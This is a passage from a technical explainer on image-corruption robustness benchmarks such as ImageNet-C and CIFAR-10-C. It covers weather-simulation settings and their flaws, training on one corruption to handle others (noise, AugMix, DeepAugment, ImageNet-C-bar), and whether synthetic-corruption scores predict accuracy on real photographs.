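Two programs with the same settings can still produce different pictures. The Hugging Face program multiplies the image and the frost by their weights twice, so its weights of 0.7 and 0.7 at the third level are really 0.49 and 0.49. It also skips the step that enlarges the snowflakes. YAMLE's frost function holds the right weights for ImageNet but stops with an error on any picture wider than 64 pixels, and its fog function fails at the usual width of 224 because the diamond-square grid needs a power of two. (The usual way round this is to make a 256 by 256 map and crop it.)

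In August 2023 a third party uploaded *Tiny ImageNet-C (Fixed)*, a copy of Tiny ImageNet-C with repaired frost images. Tiny ImageNet-C is Hendrycks and Dietterich's version of the benchmark for smaller pictures. Frost scores from the original and repaired files may not be comparable.

### How strong are the severity levels?

The two benchmarks use very different weather settings. In this table, the fog row gives the photograph's weight $t$, the frost rows give separate weights for the photograph and the frost, the snow row gives the whitened copy's weight $1-k$, and the brightness row gives the amount added.

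| Effect | Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | ImageNet-C | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Fog | CIFAR-10-C | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Frost (weight of photograph) | ImageNet-C | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Frost (weight of photograph) | CIFAR-10-C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Frost (weight of frost) | ImageNet-C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
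| Frost (weight of frost) | CIFAR-10-C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Snow | ImageNet-C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Snow | CIFAR-10-C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Brightness | ImageNet-C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Brightness | CIFAR-10-C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The strongest fog in CIFAR-10-C keeps as much of the photograph as the weakest fog in ImageNet-C, and the strongest snow whitens the image only as much as ImageNet-C's weakest snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich presumably weakened the effects because 32-by-32-pixel images have little detail to lose. A model that does well on CIFAR-10-C fog at severity 5 has therefore been tested only on fog as strong as ImageNet-C's weakest.

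The steps between severity levels are uneven too. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied the ImageNet-C effects to photographs from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, and measured how much each level changed them. One measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), falls as pixel values move further from the originals. For fog, it drops by 1.0 decibels between severities 1 and 2 but by only 0.1 between 3 and 4. This fits the code, which uses the same fog strength for levels 3 and 4 and changes only how patchy the fog is.

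Frost at severity 4 is closer in pixel values to the original photograph than frost at severity 3, with a PSNR of 10.3 against 9.7. Both levels add frost with the same weight, 0.7, but severity 4 dims the photograph slightly more, which cancels some of the brightness the frost adds. Where the photograph is 0.5 and the frost 0.8, the result is 0.91 at severity 3 and 0.885 at severity 4. Severity 4 is still slightly worse on LPIPS, a measure based on a neural network's internal features, so it may well be harder for a classifier.

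How much a corruption changes an image is a poor guide to how hard the image is to classify. Brightness at severity 5 changes images more than fog at severity 5 does (a PSNR of 9.4 versus 11.8, where lower means a larger change), yet ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors on brightened images than on foggy ones. Becker and colleagues make the same point, and treat their figures as descriptions of the images rather than predictions of how models will do.

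They mainly propose sorting image defects by cause as well as by appearance. They distinguish four causes: the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing and compression of the image, and faults in transmission or in the wider system. They also list eleven visual effects, such as noise, blur, weather, illumination and obstruction. An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and over-smoothing software can all blur a picture, but the blur differs in shape and increases for different reasons, so a detector that handles one kind may fail on another.

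Becker and colleagues tried the scheme on 59 effects from three sources: 19 in the ImageNet-C style, 24 from research on perceived image quality and 16 based on real camera and system failures. They tested object detection on 5,000 COCO photographs, mainly with YOLOv10-m, a fast detector. At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C effects generally reduced mean average precision (mAP) more than the image-quality ones, and level 3 could be severe in one program and barely measurable in another. The camera and system failures caused abrupt drops unlike those from the other two sources.

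The scheme is a way of labelling and doesn't by itself make any simulation more realistic, though it is useful for thinking about weather. Simulated fog looks like real fog, but its strength comes from a program setting rather than from distance and droplets.

### What the overlays leave out

Each of these programs lays an effect over a finished photograph, and bad weather changes much more than that. The main omissions are:

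- **Depth.** Distance has no effect on the fog, as described above, and the same goes for snow. In a real snowfall, flakes near the lens are large and blurred, while distant ones merge into a haze.
- **Snow on the ground and on objects.** The benchmark's snow is always in the air. Roads stay grey, and no car has a white roof.
- **Wet surfaces.** Rain darkens asphalt and covers it with reflections of headlights and signs. Drops drawn on the picture do neither.
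- **Lighting.** Fog and snow usually come with soft, flat light, but a sunny photograph keeps its hard shadows under any overlay.
- **People.** In real snow they wear heavy coats, carry umbrellas, drive more slowly or stay at home.

The programs also apply weather to every validation photograph, whatever it shows, so ImageNet-C includes photographs of toasters with simulated snow. This is fine for testing whether a classifier can recognise a toaster through white streaks, but a good part of the "weather" score comes from scenes where the weather could never occur.

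Depth-based fog fixes only the first problem on the list, and only for fog. Some researchers have gone further by simulating the physics, for example by rebuilding a street scene in three dimensions and drawing snow or fog inside it, or by simulating how raindrops move. These methods need more information about each scene than a single photograph provides.

### Weather from image-editing models

A newer approach is to give a generative model a photograph and an instruction such as "add heavy rain". *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these models with imgaug and albumentations, two popular libraries of overlay effects. The models were GPT-Image-1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Qwen Image Edit Plus from Alibaba and Flux Kontext from Black Forest Labs. The study used each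 method to simulate fog, rain, snow and night in 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC, a collection of driving scenes that also includes real examples of all four conditions.

Three AI models that can interpret images, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judged the edited pictures. Each model compared every edit with the original and accepted it only if the weather was convincing and the scene was otherwise unchanged. On average, the three models accepted 94.8% of Qwen's pictures and 26.3% of those from imgaug, the better of the two libraries.

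Fog was the exception. The judges accepted 61.7% and 64.2% of the two libraries' fog pictures, not far below the 73.9% for the weakest image editor, but only 3.3% of albumentations' snow pictures. Ruck and colleagues attribute the good fog results to haze being mostly a loss of contrast, which simple arithmetic can imitate. But their fog instructions mentioned only an obscured atmosphere and reduced visibility, not whether distant objects faded more than near ones, so a flat haze could pass.

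A second measurement mostly matched the jury's judgments. Ruck and colleagues used CLIP, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content, to measure how far each edited picture was from real photographs of the same weather. The average distance was 201.5 for imgaug and 46.5 for GPT-Image-1, the lowest of the editing methods. Real photographs that the researchers had held back scored between 0.2 and 3.2.

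The comparison with real weather needs more caution. Qwen's rain pictures had the same acceptance rate as real rain photographs, 93.3%, and its snow did slightly better than real snow. But the judges had no originals to compare the real photographs with, so they answered a simpler question about them. An editor may also exaggerate the weather, and heavy rain is easier to accept as rain than drizzle is. The judges often disagreed too. Google's model accepted 43.8% of the edited pictures and Anthropic's accepted 75.9%. Nobody checked the verdicts against human opinion. Ruck and colleagues trust the ranking of methods more than the percentages, which seems right. They also didn't test the ImageNet-C programs, so the figures for the libraries are only a rough guide to the benchmark.

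In 97.5% of the imgaug pictures that the jury rejected, the weather looked fake but the scene was intact. In 66.7% of the rejected Qwen pictures, the only fault was that Qwen had changed something in the scene. Changing the scene is a serious fault in a benchmark or training set because the labels come from the original photograph. If an editor removes a pedestrian while adding snow, a detector that correctly finds nobody there will lose points.

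## Does training on some corruptions help with others?

Training on one corruption helps with that corruption and usually with others that look like it. It helps much less with corruptions that look different, and sometimes makes a network worse at them. This is why it matters how closely simulated fog resembles real fog. The experiments in this section use only simulated corruptions, where researchers can measure how far the benefit spreads.

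### Early experiments with blur and noise

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, took VGG-16, a standard network trained on mostly sharp ImageNet photographs, and trained it for three more passes over the training set with blurred images included. They then tested it on several kinds of blur. Defocus spreads each point into a disk, camera shake smears it along a random, wobbly path, and horizontal motion smears it along a straight line. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

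| Extra training on | Sharp | Defocus | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original network) | 90.9% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp and defocused images | 91.0% | 87.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Sharp and shaken images | 90.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Defocused images only | 16.1% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |

Training on defocus blur improved accuracy on camera shake but slightly reduced it on horizontal motion blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that this is because defocus removes fine detail equally in every direction, while straight-line motion removes it in only one. Training on camera shake helped with all three blurs, perhaps because its random paths run in many directions.

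Training on only one corruption can make a classifier much worse on clean images. In the bottom row, three passes over defocused images cut accuracy on sharp photographs from 90.9% to 16.1%. When the training set also contained sharp images, accuracy on them hardly changed.

Early results for noise were much worse. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes such as dog, car and chair. Each network trained on one kind of corruption, such as low contrast, blur or noise, and on that corruption it beat human observers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The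 reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look rather alike to people.

Training on many image types at once didn't fix this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on all but one of their image types. They left out uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other, so each network still trained on one of the two kinds of noise. Both did well on everything they had trained on, but they got only 11% to 14% of images right on the missing noise. Guessing gets 6%, and a network trained on that noise gets over 70%.

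### Noise training with better settings

Two years later, training on noise looked far more useful. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in every batch. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and mCE fell from 77 to 64. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

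The fairer figure leaves out the benchmark's three noise corruptions. On the remaining blurs, weather and digital defects, none of which the network had trained on, accuracy still rose substantially, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

The strength of the noise mattered a lot. Training worked best with a standard deviation of about 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This is stronger than the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which is 0.38. When Rusak and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own five strengths instead, the network did better on the noise corruptions but worse on the others (45.2% against 47.1%).

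They also trained a network on speckle noise, one of the four extra corruptions. The network reached 46.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, higher than almost every earlier method, but about three quarters of the gain came from the benchmark's three noise corruptions. On the other twelve, accuracy rose by only about two points on average.

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise, which may explain why the earlier study found no transfer. In its strongest salt-and-pepper setting, 95% of the pixels were black or white. A network trained on such images may learn to recognize an object by a particular pattern of dots, which is of no use for anything else. Rusak and colleagues also started from a trained network and kept half the images clean, which probably helped.

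The gain from training on Gaussian noise was very uneven. Accuracy rose by 11 points on frosted-glass blur, 10 on pixelation and 9 on JPEG compression. In the weather group, it rose by 6 points on frost and 2 on snow, did not change on brightness, and fell by 2 on fog, for an average gain of about 1.5 points.

### Why noise training can hurt in fog

When Ford and colleagues added fog to images in memory, noise training did more harm at higher severity levels. It lowered their Inception v3 network's accuracy by about two percentage points at severity 1 (67.3% to 65.1%) and by more than eleven at severity 5 (51.0% to 39.6%). On the strongest contrast corruption, it lowered accuracy from 9.7% to 2.8%.

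The effect was much larger on CIFAR-10-C, whose files have no JPEG compression. Ford and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet, a broader version of the usual design, with fairly mild noise (a standard deviation of up to 0.1). Its average accuracy over the suite, leaving out Gaussian noise, rose from 76.3% to 81.2%, even though its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 38.0% on the strongest fog and from 85.7% to 19.4% on the strongest contrast corruption.

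Yin and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019 based on spatial frequency, which is how fine or coarse the detail in an image is. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Coarse patterns carry broad shapes, such as a dark tree against a bright sky, and fine ones carry fur, grain and sharp edges.

Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, which spreads its strength evenly over all the waves. Only one sixteenth (1/4 × 1/4) of the waves fall in the coarsest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, so about 94% of the noise lies in finer detail. Photographs, by contrast, have most of their strength in coarse waves, so noise hides their fine detail and leaves the broad shapes readable. A network trained on noisy pictures therefore learns to rely on broad shapes.

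Relying on large shapes hurts the network in the benchmark's fog, because the cloud map adds large light and dark patches that interfere with those shapes. The fog also weakens fine detail but adds little that would obscure it, so a network that still uses fine detail can do better. The contrast corruption adds no such patches, but most of the contrast it removes is coarse, because most of the contrast in photographs is coarse.

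The JPEG results of Ford and colleagues fit this account. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so it should take away the ordinary network's advantage in fog and have little effect on the noise-trained network. At severity 5, the ordinary network's accuracy in fog fell from 51.0% on images corrupted in memory to 42.9% on the saved JPEG files, while the noise-trained network's hardly changed (39.6% and 40.3%). Rusak and colleagues tested only on the saved files, so the two-point loss they found in fog may understate the harm from noise training.

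### Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment

Other methods alter the training photographs in more varied ways than adding noise.

Style transfer uses a neural network to repaint a photograph with the textures of a painting while keeping the outlines of the objects. Stylized-ImageNet is ImageNet repainted this way. A cat may have the surface of an oil landscape, so texture no longer helps to identify it, and a classifier trained on these images has to rely more on shape.

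AugMix alters several copies of a photograph and blends them into one image. Each copy goes through a random chain of simple operations, such as shifting the picture sideways or reducing the number of colour levels (posterizing). The full method also adds a loss term that penalises the network when its predictions for the original and altered versions differ.

DeepAugment passes a photograph through a network that outputs images, while distorting the values inside that network. The result shows the same subject, but with odd colours, textures or smears that would be hard to program by hand.

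AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier set of augmentations that an automatic search tuned for accuracy on clean images. To avoid training on the benchmark's corruptions, AugMix leaves out five of these operations: contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square of the picture). Rusak and colleagues note that some overlap remains. For example, posterized images look a lot like the benchmark's JPEG corruption.

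The table shows their results for ResNet-50 networks on the saved ImageNet-C files. All columns except mCE are accuracies. For "learned noise", a small second network keeps generating noise patterns that fool the classifier, and the classifier trains on them.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | mCE | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 77 | 33% | 38% | 46% | 68% |
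| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 64 | 35% | 44% | 44% | 68% |
| Style transfer | 74.6% | 45.2% | 69 | 41% | 42% | 47% | 67% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 65 | 40% | 44% | 47% | 69% |
| Learned noise | 76.1% | 50.4% | 63 | 39% | 46% | 44% | 69% |
| Learned noise and style transfer | 74.1% | 52.6% | 61 | 48% | 52% | 55% | 68% |

No single method raised accuracy in fog by more than a point. Learned noise and style transfer together raised it by nine, even though learned noise alone lowered it. Perhaps each method makes a different kind of cue unreliable, so a network trained on both has to rely on a wider range of cues. Training with learned noise also gave higher accuracy on snow than training with plain Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues attribute this to the noise generator's ability to make blotches up to three pixels wide, which look a bit like snowflakes.

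The best scores in this family come from DeepAugment. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports plain average error, not mCE, on ImageNet-C with the corruptions applied in memory. The error was 58.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 49.2% for AugMix, 46.6% for DeepAugment and 41.0% for DeepAugment and AugMix together.

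### Measuring similarity

Leaving the test corruptions out of training may not be enough, because the operations used in training can produce similar effects. Mintun and colleagues note that AugMix contains no blur, but if it shifts several copies of a photograph sideways by different amounts and blends them, the result looks like motion blur. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment, networks trained on geometric operations such as shifts did much better on motion blur than the ordinary network, while networks trained on colour operations did no better.

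To test the idea more widely, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how similar two image changes are. They took a network that had trained with only the usual cropping and mirroring, and used the values in its last hidden layer as a description of each image. Write $g(x)$ for that description of image $x$. The effect of an image change $t$ is the average shift it causes:

$$v(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[g(t(x))-g(x)\big].$$

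Two changes are similar if they shift the description in nearly the same way, even if the programs behind them have nothing in common.

An augmentation method produces many different changes, so there is a choice about how to compare it with a corruption. Mintun and colleagues use the closest one, and call the result the minimal sample distance:

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\Big\|v(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[v(c)\big]\Big\|,$$

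where $A$ is a large sample of the method's changes (100,000 in their experiments) and the expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. If a single change out of the 100,000 looks like motion blur, the distance to motion blur is small.

This matches how networks learn. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low as they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, and rose only when the share was close to zero. The average distance between the training and test corruptions, by contrast, would have grown steadily as the share fell.

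They then built 512 augmentation schemes from every combination of nine basic operations, trained a CIFAR-10 network on each, and compared distance with error on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that the schemes rank in the same order by distance and by error. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. Among the weather effects, it was 0.68 for fog, 0.66 for frost and 0.65 for snow, but only 0.27 for brightness. The correlation was also weak for pixelation and JPEG compression, at about 0.35.

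Two further results make similarity itself a more likely cause of this correlation than the variety of the training images. Variety could explain the correlation because a scheme with more operations produces more varied images, so one of them is more likely to be close to any given corruption, and the variety might help the network for some other reason. But solarizing, which produces bright pixels much as impulse noise does, brought schemes closer to impulse noise and not to motion blur, while sideways shifts brought them closer to motion blur and not to impulse noise.

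The other result comes from Mintun and colleagues, who varied the similarity directly. They sorted 100,000 AugMix image changes by their distance to the test corruptions and trained networks on small subsets. Training on about 100 of the closest changes gave results about one point better than full AugMix, while training on the most distant ones gave results about five points worse. About 1,000 randomly chosen changes were enough to match full AugMix, which normally generates millions.

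### ImageNet-C-bar

If much of the gain on ImageNet-C comes from similarity, it should shrink on corruptions that look different. To check this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, measured how far each was from ImageNet-C, and kept the ten most distant, including checkerboard patches, sparkles, concentric waves and the wobble of light through water. None is a weather effect. The researchers set the severity levels so that an ordinary network makes about as many errors on the new suite, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. They chose the ten corruptions before looking at how any augmentation method did.

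The table gives average error for ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian adds noise inside a square patch of each image. The learned-noise and DeepAugment networks came from those methods' developers, who used different training settings, so their gains over the ordinary network are approximate.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
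| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Learned noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new suite. Patch Gaussian and AugMix did about equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new suite Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept more than half. Methods with more varied training images generally kept more. To check that the new suite wasn't simply harder, Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from more data or a better design. Two did slightly worse on the new suite and three did better.

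The averages depend heavily on which corruptions are in them. Without checkerboards and "blue noise sample", a noise-like corruption, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had about the same average error on the new suite as ordinary training (57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4%).

The single corruptions also give a rough test of the frequency explanation. Blue noise sample scatters dark pixels over the picture in a fine pattern, while brown noise varies mostly over large areas. Learned-noise training cut the error on blue noise sample from 68.6% to 35.8% but raised it on brown noise from 37.5% to 41.0%. So noise training seems to help with fine noise rather than noise in general, which makes it less likely to help with fog.

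Mintun and colleagues argue that a separate set of dissimilar corruptions should be held back for final testing, because designing an augmentation in effect fits a small training set of image changes to a small test set of 15 corruptions. They don't think the benchmark's four extra corruptions can serve as a tuning set, because they are too similar to the main 15. They also suspect that similarity decides whether gains carry over to real-world defects, but they didn't test this.

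### A method from 2026

Yang and colleagues tested their 2026 method on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and the 3D corruptions, which take distance into account. The method changes the network's first layers rather than the training images. In the first few passes over the data, it compares the outputs of the filters in those layers for clean and corrupted copies of the same images. It keeps the half of the filters whose outputs change least and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed and shuffled versions of the ones it kept.

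The method lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C, 1.9 on the 3D corruptions (73.2 to 71.3), and only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar (79.4 to 78.2). Adding it to AugMix improved the ImageNet-C score by 4.7 points but made the ImageNet-C-bar score slightly worse (74.8 to 75.4). So gains can shrink on other corruptions even when a method doesn't work by altering images. With ConvNeXt-base, though, the improvement was about three points on both suites.

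In their own baseline runs, though, AugMix alone improved the ImageNet-C score by 3.9 points and the ImageNet-C-bar score by 4.6, so its gain was no smaller on the new suite. Mixup, which trains on blends of two different photographs with blended labels, gained 5.0 and 8.0. But their AugMix network did much worse on ImageNet-C than the original AugMix network, so it had less of an advantage to lose.

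### Training on fog or snow alone

Geirhos and colleagues included no weather corruptions, and the noise studies trained on noise, so we can only infer how a classifier trained on simulated fog or snow would perform on the other fourteen corruptions.

Fog training would probably help most with the contrast corruption, which the benchmark's fog closely resembles. This isn't certain, because AutoAugment includes a contrast operation, yet its distance to fog was a poor guide to its error in fog. Snow training might help with blotchy noise, since learned blotchy noise helped with snow. There is little reason to expect much improvement on pixelation, JPEG compression or most of the blurs. If the training set contained no clear photographs, the network could also get much worse at classifying them, as VGG-16 did after training only on defocused images.

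A classifier meant to handle simulated fog should therefore be trained on some. Judging by the mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, a small share is probably enough, which leaves room for many other kinds of altered images.

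## Does a good score on simulated corruptions predict performance on real photographs?

A good score on simulated corruptions sometimes predicts performance on real photographs. Classifiers that do well on simulated blur also tend to do well on blurry photographs, but a good average over all the simulated corruptions is a weak predictor of performance under most other natural shifts. The most direct evidence on real weather comes from a study of segmentation models, which ranked in much the same order on simulated and real snow but not on simulated and real fog. Clean accuracy complicates all these comparisons because models with higher clean accuracy usually score higher on every test, so the same models can do best on two tests that measure different kinds of robustness.

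### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by comparing two classifiers. Model A gets 80% on the clean test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with only five for A.

To separate robustness from general quality, they compare each model with ordinary models of the same clean accuracy. The ordinary models are 78 networks that trained on the standard ImageNet training set without any method meant to make them robust. Taori and colleagues plot each one's accuracy on the shifted test set against its clean accuracy and fit a line through the points. The height of the line at clean accuracy $x$, written $\beta(x)$, is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

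$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test set. They fit the line on a log-odds scale, which turns an accuracy $p$ into $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. On this scale, a step from 98% to 99%, which removes half of a model's errors, counts for much more than a step from 50% to 51%.

Suppose the line predicts 68% for a model with 80% clean accuracy and 82% for one with 90%. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 68 = 7 points, and model B's is 76 − 82 = −6 points.

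Now suppose that someone made A by retraining B with a new augmentation. Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy that the new method caused:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f),$$

where $f$ is the original model and $f'$ the altered one. Here it is 75 − 76 = −1 point. The augmentation raised effective robustness by 13 points, yet the retrained model is slightly worse on shifted images and much worse on clean ones. Taori and colleagues therefore look for methods that make both numbers positive.

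A ResNet-50 that Taori and colleagues trained on defocus blur shows why both are necessary. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.3 points, versus −0.4 for the same network with ordinary training. But its clean accuracy was only 31.9%, versus 76.1%, so its accuracy on ImageNetV2 must have been far lower too.

Effective robustness is also ambiguous when models have trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a large collection of Flickr photographs. Controlling for accuracy on ImageNet test images and controlling for accuracy on YFCC images led to contradictory conclusions, so the paper proposes controlling for both at once.

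### A test of 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. Besides the 78 ordinary models, 86 used some method meant to improve robustness, and most of the rest had trained on far more data. The natural shifts were of four kinds:

- ImageNetV2, and ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual places and positions.
- Single frames from two collections of video, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust (which comes from YouTube).
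- A harsher version of the video tests, in which a model has to classify a frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly to get any credit.
- ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

They then tested whether models with high effective robustness on simulated corruptions also had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2. They left out the ordinary models, which lie close to the line by construction. The Pearson correlation was 0.24, which means that one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For robustness to adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05, or almost no linear relationship.

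Robustness to simulated corruptions was uncorrelated with robustness on ObjectNet (−0.01) but correlated moderately with robustness on single video frames (0.61 and 0.52). Video frames often contain motion blur and compression damage, which may explain the moderate correlation. On the YouTube frames, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG compression scored 6.3 points higher than one with ordinary training.

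Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varies little, from about −1.4 to 2.1 points across all the models, so some of the differences must be due to chance. The correlation of 0.24 is therefore lower than it would be without them. No one has shown that ImageNetV2 contains more damaged photographs than the original test set. Hendrycks and colleagues, who disagree with Taori and colleagues, cite an analysis that puts the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 at 3.6 points, instead of 11 to 14, after correcting for bias in how the images were chosen.

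### The fog, frost and snow results

Taori and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each corruption. The table gives their figures for ImageNet-C's weather group, calculated using the saved files. "Worst frame" is the harsher video test.

| Simulated effect | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid frames | YouTube frames | ImageNet-Vid, worst frame | YouTube, worst frame | ImageNet-A |
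|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Frost | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.64 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Scores on simulated snow and frost both correlate moderately with performance on video and weakly with performance on other datasets. For ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the correlations are even lower when the corruptions are applied in memory, without JPEG compression. For fog, the correlation with ImageNetV2 performance falls from 0.28 to 0.14.

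Models that are unusually good in simulated fog tend to be unusually bad on the worst-frame tests, which require them to classify neighbouring frames consistently. This negative correlation is strong, and adversarially trained models probably account for much of it. They had the highest effective robustness on the worst-frame tests but do badly on the benchmark's contrast corruption, which closely resembles its fog.

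A corruption can predict natural robustness even when training on it does little to improve that robustness. Brightness has the highest correlations in the table for both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. But a ResNet-50 trained on the brightness corruption had an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2, almost the same as the ordinary network's −0.4. Training on frost gave 0.3, and fog gave −0.8.

The noise studies included no networks trained on weather alone, so the fog-trained network fills that gap. It was less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images (71.8% versus 76.1%) and on average over all the corruptions (37.9% versus 42.1%). That average includes fog, on which accuracy presumably improved, so accuracy on the other corruptions must have fallen by more. The training program picked a random severity level for every image, and the network probably saw few or no clear photographs,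 which would explain part of the drop in accuracy.

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to simulated corruptions is at most weakly related to robustness to natural shifts, and that most methods for improving robustness have little effect on real photographs. The main exception was training on much larger datasets.

### Blurry photographs, paintings and shop fronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied to an early draft of that study. They argued that existing natural test sets change many things at once, and they built four new test sets that change fewer.

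Real Blurry Images is the set of real photographs closest to ImageNet-C. It contains 1,000 Flickr photographs found by searching for an ImageNet class name plus the word "blurry". Hendrycks and colleagues compared networks' errors on it with their average error on ImageNet-C's four blur corruptions. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s except the last.

| Network | Error on clean images | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blurry photographs |
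|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Extra attention layers | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% |
| Style transfer | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% |
| First trained on 14 million images | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
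| ResNet-152 (larger network) | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

Every method that reduced errors on simulated blur also reduced them on real blur, and the correlation between the last two columns is about 0.88. Clean accuracy can't explain the best result, because the network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had a slightly higher error rate than the ordinary one on clean images but a rate seven points lower on real blurry photographs.

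Gains are larger on simulated blur than on real blur. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on simulated blur by 20 points and the error on real blur by seven. The gap is smaller for methods that don't involve augmentation. The larger network improved by seven points on simulated blur and 4.4 on real blur. DeepAugment beats that network by three points on simulated blur, but the two are level on real blur. The real-blur test has only 1,000 photographs, so differences of a point or so between networks could easily be due to chance.

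ImageNet-R, another of the new test sets, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix cut a ResNet-50's error on it from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%. So augmentation can help with images other than edited test photographs.

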